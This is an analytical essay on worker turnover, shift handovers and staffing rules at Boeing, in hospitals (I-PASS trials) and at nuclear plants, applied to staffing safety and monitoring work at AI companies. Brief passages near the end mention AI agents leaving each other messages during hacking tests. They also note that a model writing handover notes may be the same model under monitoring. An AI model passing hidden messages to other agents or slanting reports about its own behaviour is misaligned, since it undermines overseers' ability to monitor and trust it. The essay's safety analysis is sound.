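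The FAA raised the limit to 42 after its inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025), and in May 2026 it completed a review for 47. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* describes the cap as lifted since October 2025, but The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* describes output as still capped at 42 in May. Either way, Boeing went through an FAA review before increasing its rate.

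Boeing had permission to raise output to 47 aircraft a month, but output took longer than planned to settle at that rate because wing production lagged, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Boeing now aims for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said that Renton cannot make 57 a month with the current safety and quality processes, so the company has added a line in Everett, Washington. That line cleared one regulatory step in November 2026 but still had to pass an FAA audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from it, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026). The new line also needs experienced mechanics, and any who move from Renton leave gaps there.

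It is hard to tell how much the cap itself improved quality. Investigations and a machinists' strike kept output well below 38 a month in 2024 anyway, according to Newsday. Boeing was also changing its training, instructions and inspections. It reports that unfinished work on 737s leaving the factory has halved since March 2024. Boeing (2026) also reports 30% to 40% less rework on fuselages from Spirit's former plant in Wichita since buying it, but that improvement has little to do with the experience of mechanics at Renton. In the survey, four months after the cap began, fewer than half of staff gave a favourable answer about schedule pressure, so limiting output does not remove that pressure by itself.

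A cap also needs a test for when to raise it. One of Boeing's six main indicators is the share of current employees who are proficient in core skills. This share is a better test than the number of people hired, but it can be high even when only one person can do a rare task. Boeing's commercial aircraft chief, Stephanie Pope, said the company uses a safety risk assessment to decide when it is ready for the next production rate, according to Khaleej Times' *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (2026). Boeing also assessed its own readiness before the accident, but the FAA now checks that assessment.

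The FAA has also been returning to Boeing, in stages, the power to issue the certificates that declare some new aircraft safe to fly. Since September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA have issued them in alternate weeks, under a decision the FAA (2025) announced that month. Comparing the two sets of aircraft might show whether Boeing's checks are weaker.

California's DMV can already restrict a robotaxi fleet in a similar way. What to cap is less obvious at a frontier AI company, because a chatbot can gain millions of users without the company hiring anyone. The number of model releases or simultaneous large training runs would better reflect how much work its testers and monitors have to do.

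### Turnover and performance in other organisations

One factory can't show whether losing experienced people usually harms performance. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (2013), a meta-analysis by Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw, pooled 110 independent correlations between turnover and performance from earlier studies. The average was −0.15, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of organisations with below-average turnover would perform better than average, compared with 45% of those with above-average turnover.

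That effect is small, and Julie Hancock and colleagues found an even smaller average of −0.03 in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (2013), although the relationship was stronger in some settings. Average performance is also a poor guide to the risk of rare accidents, because a company could have good profits and satisfied customers for years while only one employee knew how to open a door plug.

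Nearly all of this research is correlational. Turnover may harm performance, but people also leave organisations that are doing badly, and bad managers can cause both turnover and poor performance. Hospital researchers have tracked more closely how staff changes affect patients.

*The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (2022), by Ken Moon and colleagues, came closer to separating cause from effect. It studied a Chinese electronics factory where workers tended to quit just after payday. Mobile devices made in the weeks just after payday later failed about 10% more often than those made just before it, when few people quit. The calendar sets paydays, so poor quality could not have caused the timing. Workers who stayed might also have been less careful after being paid, but the result fits the idea that replacing people on an assembly line leads to faults that inspectors miss.

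### New workers and familiar teams

New workers also get hurt more often. In *Examining job tenure and lost-time claim rates in Ontario, Canada* (2013), Sara Morassaei and colleagues found that from 1999 to 2008, people in their first month in a job claimed for injuries requiring time off work at more than three times the rate of people with over a year's experience. Some of the difference may arise because dangerous jobs have more newcomers. Injuries to workers differ from mistakes that endanger others, but both can come from not recognising a hazard.

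In *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (2009), Robert Huckman, Bradley Staats and David Upton studied project teams at an Indian software company. They measured familiarity as the average number of times each pair of team members had worked together before. Teams with more familiarity performed better. Performance was also related to members' years in their role, but not consistently to their years at the company. In a 2013 article, Huckman and Staats reported that a 50% increase in familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects.

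The study doesn't prove that familiarity caused the improvement, because managers may keep successful teams together. If familiarity was the cause, a company could lose competence by reorganising its teams, as OpenAI repeatedly did with its safety staff, even if nobody resigned. Newly hired experts would not immediately make up for that loss, because they would also have to get used to each other.

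### When turnover helps

Some departures do little harm. Park and Shaw found a correlation of only −0.01 between dismissal rates and organizational performance, compared with −0.15 for voluntary departures. A likely reason is that managers mostly dismiss poor performers, so the gain from replacing them offsets the cost of training someone new.

For some staff, a moderate amount of turnover can be better than none. W. Stanley Siebert and Nikolay Zubanov studied 325 shops of a British retailer in *Searching for the Optimal Level of Employee Turnover* (2009). Productivity was highest at a moderate level of turnover among part-time staff, but higher turnover among the full-time core staff went with lower productivity. Mechanics who work on aircraft doors seem much more like the full-time core staff, since their skills take longer to learn.

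Newcomers can also bring knowledge that an organisation lacks. James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) shows how, using a computer simulation. The simulated newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the organisation could still learn from them because they had not yet adopted everyone else's beliefs. At Texas City, where experienced crews had grown used to overfilling the tower, a newcomer used to better practice at another refinery might have asked why. But they would have needed the confidence to ask and a supervisor willing to listen.

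Boeing is unlikely to have gained much in this way. Its staff losses in 2020 fell most heavily on people near retirement, not on poor performers, and many of their replacements had no manufacturing experience. Park and Shaw found the most harmful relationship, −0.17, for downsizing, the kind of turnover Boeing had.

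## Hospital handovers and staff changes: measured effects

Hospitals have much better data on handovers than a single case such as the missing bolts at Boeing, which can't show how often a missing record leads to an accident. A large hospital hands over hundreds of patients at every change of shift and records what happens to each, so researchers can count errors before and after a hospital changes its routine, or compare wards that changed with wards that did not. In the best-known study, medical errors fell by 23% after doctors in nine hospitals learned a fixed handover routine called I-PASS. In later randomised trials, handovers also improved, but patients did not clearly benefit. Deaths are slightly more common when nurses are short-handed and when doctors change, although some of those patients were sicker to begin with.

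### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a sequence that a departing doctor follows for every patient. Suppose a day doctor is going home and a six-year-old girl with asthma is staying overnight.

| Part | In the girl's case |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is stable but could get worse, so the night doctor should keep an eye on her. |
| Patient summary | She came in this morning with an asthma attack and now needs her inhaler every three hours. |
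| Action list | Examine her at 10 p.m. and look at her chest X-ray, which is due by nine. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If she needs the inhaler more than once every two hours, call the intensive care team. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor repeats the main points in his own words and asks whether she has ever needed a ventilator. |

Doctors often cover the first three parts without training, but they cover the last two less often. A contingency plan passes on the day doctor's judgment as well as the facts, so the night doctor doesn't have to decide alone how much wheezing is too much. When the night doctor repeats the information at the end, the day doctor can catch a misunderstanding before she leaves. At Texas City, two men on the day shift understood the same instruction about an outlet valve differently, and neither found out in time.

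The hospitals in the main study did much more than teach the sequence of five headings. Their doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched real handovers and commented on them. The hospitals also ran a computer course and a publicity campaign with posters. The study measured the effect of the whole package, so it can't show how much a company would gain by adopting the sequence alone.

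### Nine hospitals, before and after

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study led by the Boston paediatrician Amy Starmer, covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards in the United States and Canada. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the handover program, I-PASS, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year. Errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. The new handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient, no longer than the old ones.

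A nurse at each hospital searched the medical records and incident reports for errors five days a week, and the doctors reported others in surveys after their shifts. Two physicians classified each suspected error without knowing which period it came from. They agreed about 70% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. The nurses knew which period it was, so they might have searched less thoroughly once the new routine was in place, although the researchers had trained them to search the same way throughout.

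Results varied a lot between hospitals. Errors fell by a statistically significant amount at six of the nine. At one of these, they dropped from 54 to 30 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17%. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22 to 26, though the rise may have been due to chance. Handovers improved at all nine, so better communication did not reliably lead to fewer errors.

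Medication errors made up half of the total before the change and hardly fell. The biggest drop was in the "other" category. Errors in taking a patient's history or examining them went from 43 to none. A better evening handover is very unlikely to have prevented all of these, so the reviewers may have started to classify some such errors differently.

In an earlier pilot on two children's wards, the same researchers found a larger fall in errors, from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, as McCarthy, Motala and colleagues report in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (2025). The pilot used an older checklist and also moved the handover to a quiet private room. Errors fell by 46% on the two wards and by 23% in the nine hospitals. Effects often shrink in later studies because the first test of an idea usually takes place where people are most committed to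 it.

### A larger study with weaker measurements

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) describes the extension of the programme to 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, and to doctors who treat adults. The project ran from 2015 to 2017 and involved 2,735 residents, who are doctors in specialist training. Before it began, 20% of spoken handovers usually or always contained all five parts. In the second half of the year after the launch, 66% did. For written handovers, the share rose from 10% to 74%.

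Harm from bad handovers fell by 47%. However, the researchers measured harm this time by surveying residents instead of having nurses search records. At the end of each stint on a ward, residents were asked how many patients had come to harm because of a problematic handover. Only 59% of the surveys came back. The residents also knew about the programme, and a doctor who has just learned a better way to hand over may be less inclined to blame a handover when something goes wrong.

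Major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 events per doctor per year, but these rates are based on few cases. The hospitals collected 245 survey responses before the launch, each covering two to four weeks. If the average was three weeks, residents reported only about 24 major events in total in those responses.

Six of the authors hold shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no ties to the company analysed the data. Christopher Landrigan, one of the six, said in *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication* that the programme reduces harmful errors by 30% to 50% in almost any setting. According to the same article, a hospital typically needs two or three years to introduce it. A team that doubles in size every year would consist mostly of new people before it had finished introducing the routine.

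### What the hospitals would have done anyway

All of these studies compared hospitals with their own past, so they don't show what would have happened without I-PASS. Suppose errors at nine similar hospitals that didn't adopt I-PASS had fallen from 24.5 to 22 per 100 admissions over the same period. I-PASS would then account for 3.2 of the 5.7 errors avoided per 100 admissions, a little over half.

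Errors might have fallen anyway for several reasons. Most hospitals run more than one safety project at a time. People tend to work more carefully when they are being watched. A hospital may also sign up for a handover programme after an unusually bad spell, and the next year would probably have been better regardless. In July 2011, new US rules limited first-year residents to 16-hour shifts, midway through the study for the American hospitals that had started in January.

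Starmer's study had some protection against these problems. The nine hospitals started at different times, so a single outside event could not easily explain the results at all of them. The rate of unpreventable adverse events hardly changed, from 3.0 per 100 admissions before to 2.8 after, and it should have fallen too if the nurses had simply become less thorough. But another safety project would also have reduced preventable harm without changing unpreventable harm, so this check can't separate the effect of I-PASS from that of another project.

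Most research on handovers relies on before-and-after comparisons, which is a weakness. *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of 41 studies, found that 93% of them used this design.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the new routine. Two of the I-PASS trials used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every unit eventually adopts the routine, in an order set by lottery. During the rollout, some units have switched and others haven't, so researchers can separate the routine's effect from general changes over time. A third trial, in Vancouver, tested a different checklist, which half of the teams received.

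| Trial | Size | Effect on handovers | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intensive care, I-PASS | 8 units, 1,083 rated handovers | A poor handover left doctors unprepared 7.2% of the time, against 10.2% | No significant change in length of stay, time on a ventilator or repeat intubations |
| Argentine children's intensive care, I-PASS | 6 units, 1,465 patient records | Significantly more complete | 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, with or without I-PASS |
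| Vancouver medical wards, other checklist | 18 teams, 1,168 patients | 34% more patients handed over | Errors for 4.8% of patients handed over, against 4.1% without the checklist |

*Effect of Standardized Handoff Curriculum on Improved Clinician Preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and colleagues, 2018) describes the American trial. MDedge's *Short Takes* reports the main result as an odds ratio of 0.19, meaning the odds of a doctor feeling unprepared fell by 81%. The raw percentages in the table imply a fall of only about 32%. The difference comes from the statistical model, which in this kind of trial normally adjusts for differences between units and changes over time. The margin of error is wide, from a 26% reduction to a 97% reduction, so the handovers probably improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

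Supporters of I-PASS make two reasonable arguments that fit the Argentine trial badly. The first is that intensive care units are already so careful that a better handover can prevent little further harm, but the trial's units had 60 preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days, which left plenty to prevent. The second is that by 2018 most doctors had heard of structured handovers, which would have improved handovers in the comparison group too, but handovers still became more complete when the units switched. The trial's margin of error ran from a 26% reduction in harm to a 34% increase. That narrowly rules out the 30% reduction found in the nine hospitals, at least in those six units.

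The Vancouver result is less informative than it looks. Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018), in *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*, gave residents a 45-minute lesson on which patients to hand over and what to mention. At night one doctor looked after more than 100 patients, so the day teams handed over only a few. The researchers found 12 errors among 250 patients in one group and 8 among 196 in the other, far too few to detect a modest benefit. They also looked for errors only among patients who had been handed over. If the lesson helped mainly by bringing overlooked patients to the night doctor's attention, the comparison would have missed that benefit.

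A German trial designed its comparison group more carefully. Doctors on seven intensive care wards used a handover checklist on a tablet during some periods and an irrelevant checklist, about matters such as insurance and vaccinations, during others, so that the novelty of the tablet and the feeling of being in a study were the same in both. Across 1,038 admissions there was no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions. Patients' organ function in the first 24 hours did differ, but two versions of the same review report opposite directions. McCarthy and colleagues' article says it was worse with the real checklist, while *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the version published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, says it was better.

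The reviewers concluded with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm. They acknowledged that the evidence for a benefit to patients comes almost entirely from I-PASS's developers, and that independent studies with stronger designs more often found no benefit. They initially rated the certainty "low" because most of the studies were before-and-after comparisons, then raised it partly because similar routines had worked in fields such as air travel. Using the hospital evidence to support structured handovers in another industry is therefore partly circular.

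The evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a shorter routine that nurses often use, was of low certainty. McCarthy and colleagues cite a review of how closely staff followed SBAR after training, which found large improvements only in classrooms and small to moderate gains on working wards. A trainer who tests people at the end of a course will probably overestimate how well they will do on shift.

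In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) examined 705 written handovers and found that eight of nine quality measures were still better 18 months after the training. Readmissions did not change significantly. Together, the trials give good evidence that training makes handovers more complete, but much weaker evidence that patients then do better. Several of the trials were too small or measured the wrong things to settle whether patients benefit.

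### Shifts with too few nurses

A complete handover does little for a nurse who has no time to act on it. Jack Needleman, a health services researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, measured the effect of short staffing at a large American teaching hospital. His team had records of nearly 198,000 patients and 177,000 eight-hour nursing shifts in 43 units, according to UCLA Health's *Risk of hospital patient mortality increases with nurse staffing shortfalls, study finds*.

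Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality*, compared registered nurse staffing on each shift with the hospital's target and looked for shifts at least eight nursing hours short, equivalent to one nurse missing for the whole shift. Each such shift a patient went through was associated with a 2% higher risk of death (margin of error 1% to 3%). The average patient went through three of them, so the risk was about 6% higher than on a unit that always met its target, as HCPLive's *Stay on target nurse staffing levels and patient mortality* reports. If two in every 100 patients would have died with full staffing, a 6% increase means one extra death for about every 830 patients, which is too few for a nurse or manager to notice from experience.

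Older studies mostly compared well-staffed hospitals with badly staffed ones, which may also have differed in wealth, equipment or the health of their patients. Needleman's team avoided that problem by studying a single hospital. It was a good one, with deaths at 61% of the number expected for such patients and 84% of shifts close to or above the staffing target. The study is still observational. A bad flu season, for example, might bring in sicker patients and keep nurses at home in the same week. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but hospital records don't fully capture how ill someone is.

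The study found a larger effect, 4% per shift, when unusually many patients arrived, left or moved between units. It calls this "patient turnover", which is different from nurses leaving their jobs. Patient turnover resembles surge demand, because the same number of nurses have more to do. Every arrival and transfer also requires a handover, so rushed handovers may cause part of the extra risk. A fixed minimum number of staff would not solve this problem, since the shift that needs an extra nurse may already meet the minimum.

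### When the doctor changes

An engineer leaving a team is much more like a resident finishing a rotation than a doctor finishing a shift. The day doctor comes back in the morning and can answer questions, but after a few weeks' rotation the resident moves to another ward or hospital, and all the patients pass to a doctor who doesn't know them.

Joshua Denson and colleagues studied changes of doctor during hospital stays in a 2016 JAMA article, using 230,701 discharges from ten American hospitals for military veterans. Among patients whose first-year doctor changed during their stay, 3.5% died in hospital, compared with 2.0% of other patients. After the researchers adjusted for age, illness and other differences, their odds of death were 12% higher. When the first-year doctor and a more senior resident both changed, the odds were 18% higher.

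The raw percentages correspond to 78% higher odds, so the adjustment removed most of the gap. The main reason is probably length of stay. If rotations last four weeks, a patient who stays three days has about an 11% chance of being there for a changeover, while one who stays two weeks has a 50% chance and is usually sicker. The remaining 12% might be due to the changeover or to differences in illness that the adjustment missed.

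To check the main result, Denson's team also compared patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with patients admitted two weeks later, when no changeover was near. When patients fall ill doesn't depend on the rotation schedule, so the two groups should have been about equally sick. Deaths did not differ significantly between them. This comparison included fewer patients and could have missed a small effect, but it makes the main result look less secure.

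Anaesthetists sometimes hand over in the middle of an operation. A meta-analysis from June 2026, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, found a clear association between these handovers and harm to patients. All its studies were observational, and long, difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift. Melanie Meersch and colleagues avoided this problem in a German trial, published in JAMA in 2022, by randomly assigning 1,817 patients at 12 hospitals to keep the same anaesthetist or have a complete handover during surgery. Of the patients with a handover, 30% died, were readmitted or had a serious complication, compared with 33% of those without, a difference well within the range of chance. At least for planned handovers between qualified anaesthetists, the extra harm in the observational studies seems to have come from the operations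 rather than the handovers.

### The arrival of new doctors

Every July in the United States and every August in England, thousands of newly qualified doctors start work and the residents above them move up a year. This changeover is the closest thing in medicine to a fast-growing company's hiring round, and its known date makes it useful for research.

Studies of how patients fare when new doctors start work have produced conflicting results. John Young and colleagues reviewed 39 studies in 2011 and found that the larger and better ones more often showed a rise in deaths and a loss of efficiency, while many others showed no change. In England, Min Hua Jen and colleagues compared emergency patients admitted on the first Wednesday in August, when the new doctors start, with those admitted a week earlier. The odds of death were 6% higher for the August group, a result of borderline statistical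 significance.

In 2013, Anupam Jena and colleagues offered a possible explanation by studying heart attack patients in American hospitals and separating those at high risk of dying from the rest. In hospitals with many residents, 18.8% of high-risk patients died in May and 22.7% in July. In hospitals with few or no residents, the figures were 22.5% and 22.8%. This second group provides an estimate of seasonal change, which the nine-hospital study of I-PASS lacked. Subtracting its rise of 0.3 percentage points leaves a rise of 3.6 points in the hospitals with many residents. Death rates for low-risk patients did not differ between the months, so a study that averages all patients together could easily find no effect.

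If that is right, newcomers cope with ordinary cases and do worse with the hardest ones. In May the residents in the teaching hospitals had nearly a year's experience, and their high-risk patients did better than those at other hospitals. A company could therefore send routine alarms to its newest staff and unusual ones to more experienced people, although the newcomers would then need another way to practise on hard cases.

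Inexperience also seems to matter after training. James Goodwin and colleagues compared hospital doctors by their years in the job, using records of older Americans with government health insurance. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3% for patients of doctors in their first year and 3.0% for patients of those in their second, with little improvement after that. MDedge concluded that new hospital doctors may need more monitoring and support. Some of the difference may come from weaker doctors leaving after a year. Still, these doctors were fully qualified, much like the experienced engineers AI companies recruit from one another, and they appear to have done worst in their first year in a new post.

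### Nurses and senior doctors who leave

A 2024 BMJ study by Giuseppe Moscelli and colleagues linked the employment records of about 236,000 nurses and 41,800 senior doctors in England's public hospitals with the outcomes of 8.1 million patients over nine years. When nurse turnover was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation, there were 35 more deaths within 30 days per 100,000 emergency admissions. For senior doctors, the figure was 14.

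Thirty-five in 100,000 is about one patient in 2,900. The effect is large enough to matter in a national health service but far too small for one ward to detect. As in the turnover research on companies, poor outcomes could also be part of the reason staff leave. Moscelli's data also can't separate the loss of experienced people from the shortage of staff while their posts are empty. A hospital that replaced every leaver on the same day would avoid the shortage but still lose the experience.

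### How many handovers it takes to see an effect

Researchers can detect these effects only because hospitals treat enormous numbers of broadly similar patients. An AI company can use the same methods only for events that happen often.

A monitoring desk with three shifts a day has 1,095 handovers a year. Suppose one handover in 1,000 leads to a serious incident and a better routine would prevent 30% of those incidents. The company would need about 148,000 handovers under each routine for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, according to the usual sample-size formula. Collecting that many would take the desk 135 years before the change and another 135 after it.

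Small errors are much easier to count. If the incoming monitor misses an open problem in 20 of every 100 handovers, about 610 handovers under each routine would be enough to detect a fall to 14. The desk makes that many in less than seven months. A supervisor could compare the problems open at the end of each shift with those the next person knew about. In the Argentine trial, however, handovers improved and harm did not, so a company that counted only missed items would know that its staff were communicating better but not whether it was safer.

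A company with several desks could also randomise by introducing the routine at one desk a month, in an order chosen by lottery. This would give it a stepped-wedge trial at almost no extra cost. The trial works best if the desks do similar jobs and little else changes while it runs, but in a company that replaces its models every few months, something else will always change.

A mistake in running an AI system can also harm far more people than a bad handover on a ward, which usually endangers one patient. One edit to Grok's prompt reached every user. Hospitals can learn what normally happens from thousands of other patients, whereas OpenAI has had one break-in at Hugging Face to study. These methods can at most establish that the average rate of harm is low, which is weak evidence about the rare handover where a mistake could cause widespread harm.

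The parts of I-PASS aren't specific to medicine. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, a contingency plan for the staff on duty might have been to stop the run if agents began leaving each other messages again. That plan would have required someone to tell the staff about the first message board.

### Handover notes written by AI

Hospitals have begun to use language models to write the notes that accompany a patient, and AI companies can easily use them to write handover notes for their own shifts. Most of the studies from 2025 and 2026 cover summaries of a hospital stay or notes for patients going home, which are easier to write than a shift handover because the stay is already over.

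One exception is a December 2024 study in which Vince Hartman and colleagues tested AI-written notes for patients moving from an emergency department to a ward, using models that were already old by then. Physicians rated the AI notes 4.0 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.1 for safety, compared with 4.4 and 4.5 for the doctors' own notes.

Later results are better. In an August 2025 study of 100 hospital stays, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries until the text met a quality standard. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the text by other physicians, and the researchers concluded that the AI summaries were better. That is probably right, but editors notice clumsy or wrong sentences more easily than missing facts, so a fluent summary that leaves out a fact might need few edits.

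*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, from October 2025, reports six omissions and one invented detail in 50 discharge notes drafted for emergency patients by the AI system Y-KNOT-EDN. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for each of the six patients with omissions, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item as the AI's draft, which suggests that most of the omissions were unimportant. The comparison favours the AI less than it seems to, because the researchers started from the AI's omissions and did not search the handwritten notes for items that only the physicians forgot.

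The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted it when checking the draft, and the least experienced one left it in. One mistake by one person proves little, but a company that relies on staff to check AI drafts should find out whether new staff catch as many errors as experienced staff. It can do this by planting a few false statements in practice notes.

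Newer models make fewer mistakes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, published in June 2025, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations out of date, on summaries of 100 visits. The summaries were generally accurate but contained inventions and left out relevant facts. The average error had little potential for harm. In a July 2026 study of notes from intensive care rounds, *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, a larger and newer model did significantly better than an earlier one. Its notes were longer and left out less, but longer notes also contained somewhat more false additions and take doctors more time to check. The September 2026 review *For the record* found that AI notes tend to score well for organisation and thoroughness, though some still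 contain omissions or inventions serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

A model can summarise only what somebody has recorded. The one-line log entry at Texas City omitted the level in the tower, so no summary of it could have included that level. AI may help more by finding old records relevant to a current problem. If OpenAI's responders on July 5 had asked a model to search for earlier incidents involving Artifactory, it could have shown them the alarm of June 27, provided it had access to both sets of files. The contingency plan is harder to delegate to a model because it depends on the departing person's worries, which they may never have written down.

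At an AI company, the model that writes the handover note may be the same one the night shift is supposed to monitor, a problem hospitals don't have. If the model's behaviour is in doubt, so is its summary of that behaviour, and the departing monitor should write the note herself or use a different model.

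## Nuclear control rooms: no licensed crew, no operation

An American nuclear plant is not allowed to run a reactor without a minimum number of licensed operators, whereas a hospital keeps treating patients when a shift is a nurse short. A company that wants to run more reactors therefore has to train operators first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, built much of this system after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The crew there already had licences, but their training had not prepared them for the failure they faced.

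### Four linked rules

Section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations sets the minimum crew. One running reactor needs two operators and two senior operators, who may also direct others. NRC's *§ 50.54 Conditions of licenses* requires one senior operator to be in the control room at all times and another licensed person to be at the controls. If someone falls ill, a plant's operating limits typically allow up to two hours to find a replacement. An operator whose relief is late has to stay, whereas the night lead operator at Texas City went home an hour early during a startup.

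Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may handle a reactor's controls. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only if the licensed operator at the controls knows and consents. xAI had no comparable rule in July 2025, when a change to other code reactivated old instructions for Grok.

Part 55 of the regulations sets out how a person earns and keeps a licence. Section 50.120 extends the training requirements to staff without licences, such as maintenance technicians. Both rely on a "systems approach to training", which eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) defines in five steps:

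1. Analyse the job.
2. Work out from the analysis what a trained person should be able to do.
3. Design and give the training.
4. Test whether trainees have mastered it.
5. Watch how they perform on the job, and revise the training.

At Texas City the fifth step might have revealed that crews overfilled the tower in most startups.

Part 26 normally limits operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, and it requires a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. The day board operator at Texas City worked 84 hours a week for four weeks, which would have broken the weekly limit.

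Without a limit on hours, a plant can meet the minimum crew rule by making a few people work long hours. The NRC told plants in 1982 to adopt policies against fatigue, but binding limits on hours took effect only in October 2009. Before then, an operator at the St. Lucie plant in Florida complained, "So we sit here at minimum staff, and we work all these hours." His employer said it exceeded the staffing requirements, according to *NRC to give fatigued nuclear workers some relief*, a news story reposted by the campaign group TMIA.

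The minimum also leaves out staff who may be needed in an emergency. NRC's *Issue 175* notes that it covers only licensed operators, while separate rules require a fire brigade and emergency responders. A plant that gives one person two of these jobs could have enough people on the rota and still be short-handed in a fire.

Crews can also break the rule by accident. At the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina in November 1994, both operators left the control room while the reactor was running. For about four minutes a senior operator and three trainees watched the plant, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995). One trainee realised his supervisor had gone, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back.

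### From trainee to licensed operator

Suppose a plant hires a woman who has never worked with reactors. Federal rules don't set the length of her training, so the first two durations below are typical.

| Stage | Length | Test | If she fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work outside the control room | Often two or three years | The plant's own checks, task by task | More practice |
| Licence class | 18 months to two years | The plant's exams and simulator sessions | The plant can hold her back or drop her |
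| Licence examination | A few weeks | Written exam, plant walkthrough and simulator test | She can reapply after two months |
| Licensed work | Six years, renewable | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years | The NRC can keep her off duty until she has retrained |

A trainee operator starts by checking pumps, reading gauges and opening valves around the plant, which teaches her what the switches in the control room move. In the licence class she studies reactor physics and the plant's systems, and practises on a simulator that copies the control room. Before applying for her licence, she must carry out five major changes in reactor power. She can do these on the simulator only if it also models the fuel now in the reactor.

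The written exam samples 14 subjects, including instruments and emergency procedures, and the pass mark is 80%. In the operating test, examiners walk through the plant with the candidate and give her faults to handle on the simulator. They also judge how well she works with the rest of a crew, because the crew can't use a correct diagnosis that she doesn't share.

If she fails, she can reapply two months after the first refusal, six months after the second and two years after each later one. Each time, her employer must describe her extra training and certify that she is ready. She can ask the NRC to excuse her from any part she has already passed.

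The licence covers only specified controls at one named facility. It expires if the operator moves to another company, but the NRC can waive some or all of the tests for a new one if she has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant and has learned the new plant's procedures. The US Navy had no such check for the sailors it lent to the McCain. AI companies could use a similar waiver for engineers they recruit from one another, who would skip tests on what they already know but still have to show that they have learned the local system.

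### The requalification cycle

Requalification starts as soon as an operator is licensed. Plants typically divide the two-year programme into cycles and repeat the same training each week for a different crew, according to the NRC's guidance for inspectors. With six crews, each would spend about 17 of the 104 weeks in training.

Part 55 lists 27 exercises for these programmes, 12 of them annual and the rest every two years. The annual ones include startups, shutdowns and the loss of coolant or electrical power. A plant may replace the list with a programme based on its own job analysis, if the NRC approves. Operators can use a simulator to do what they have no chance to do at the real plant, which solves the problem that Boeing had with door plugs.

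She must also work at least five 12-hour shifts every three months. If she works fewer, perhaps because of an office posting, she must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. Those hours must include a full tour of the plant and the shift turnover procedures.

The employer runs most of these tests. Until 1994, the NRC itself tested every operator once during the six-year licence. It then dropped that requirement and relied on its powers to approve each plant's programme and inspect its exams (NRC, 1994). *Information Notice No. 95-24* (NRC, 1995) warned plants about weaknesses that inspectors had found in requalification programmes. Employers know the work best but also need people back on shift, so an outsider has to check the exams from time to time.

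### Changing the shift

A typical control room turnover starts before the shift ends. The incoming operator reads the log entries made since her last shift. She then walks along the control panels with the person she is replacing, who explains any lit alarms, tests in progress and equipment out of service. The walk gives them a chance to find something neither had thought to mention. Some safety equipment is allowed to be out of service for only a limited time, so they also check how many hours remain. Both sign a checklist, she says she has the watch, and the senior operator briefs the new crew.

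After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required turnover checklists that cover essential equipment. Two valves on the plant's backup water supply had been shut when they should have been open, probably since a test two days earlier, and several shifts had failed to notice. During the accident, the crew took eight minutes to find them. President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome but added to the confusion.

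### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed seconds later but stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room had gone out when the valve was signaled to shut, and the operators took this to mean that it had shut.

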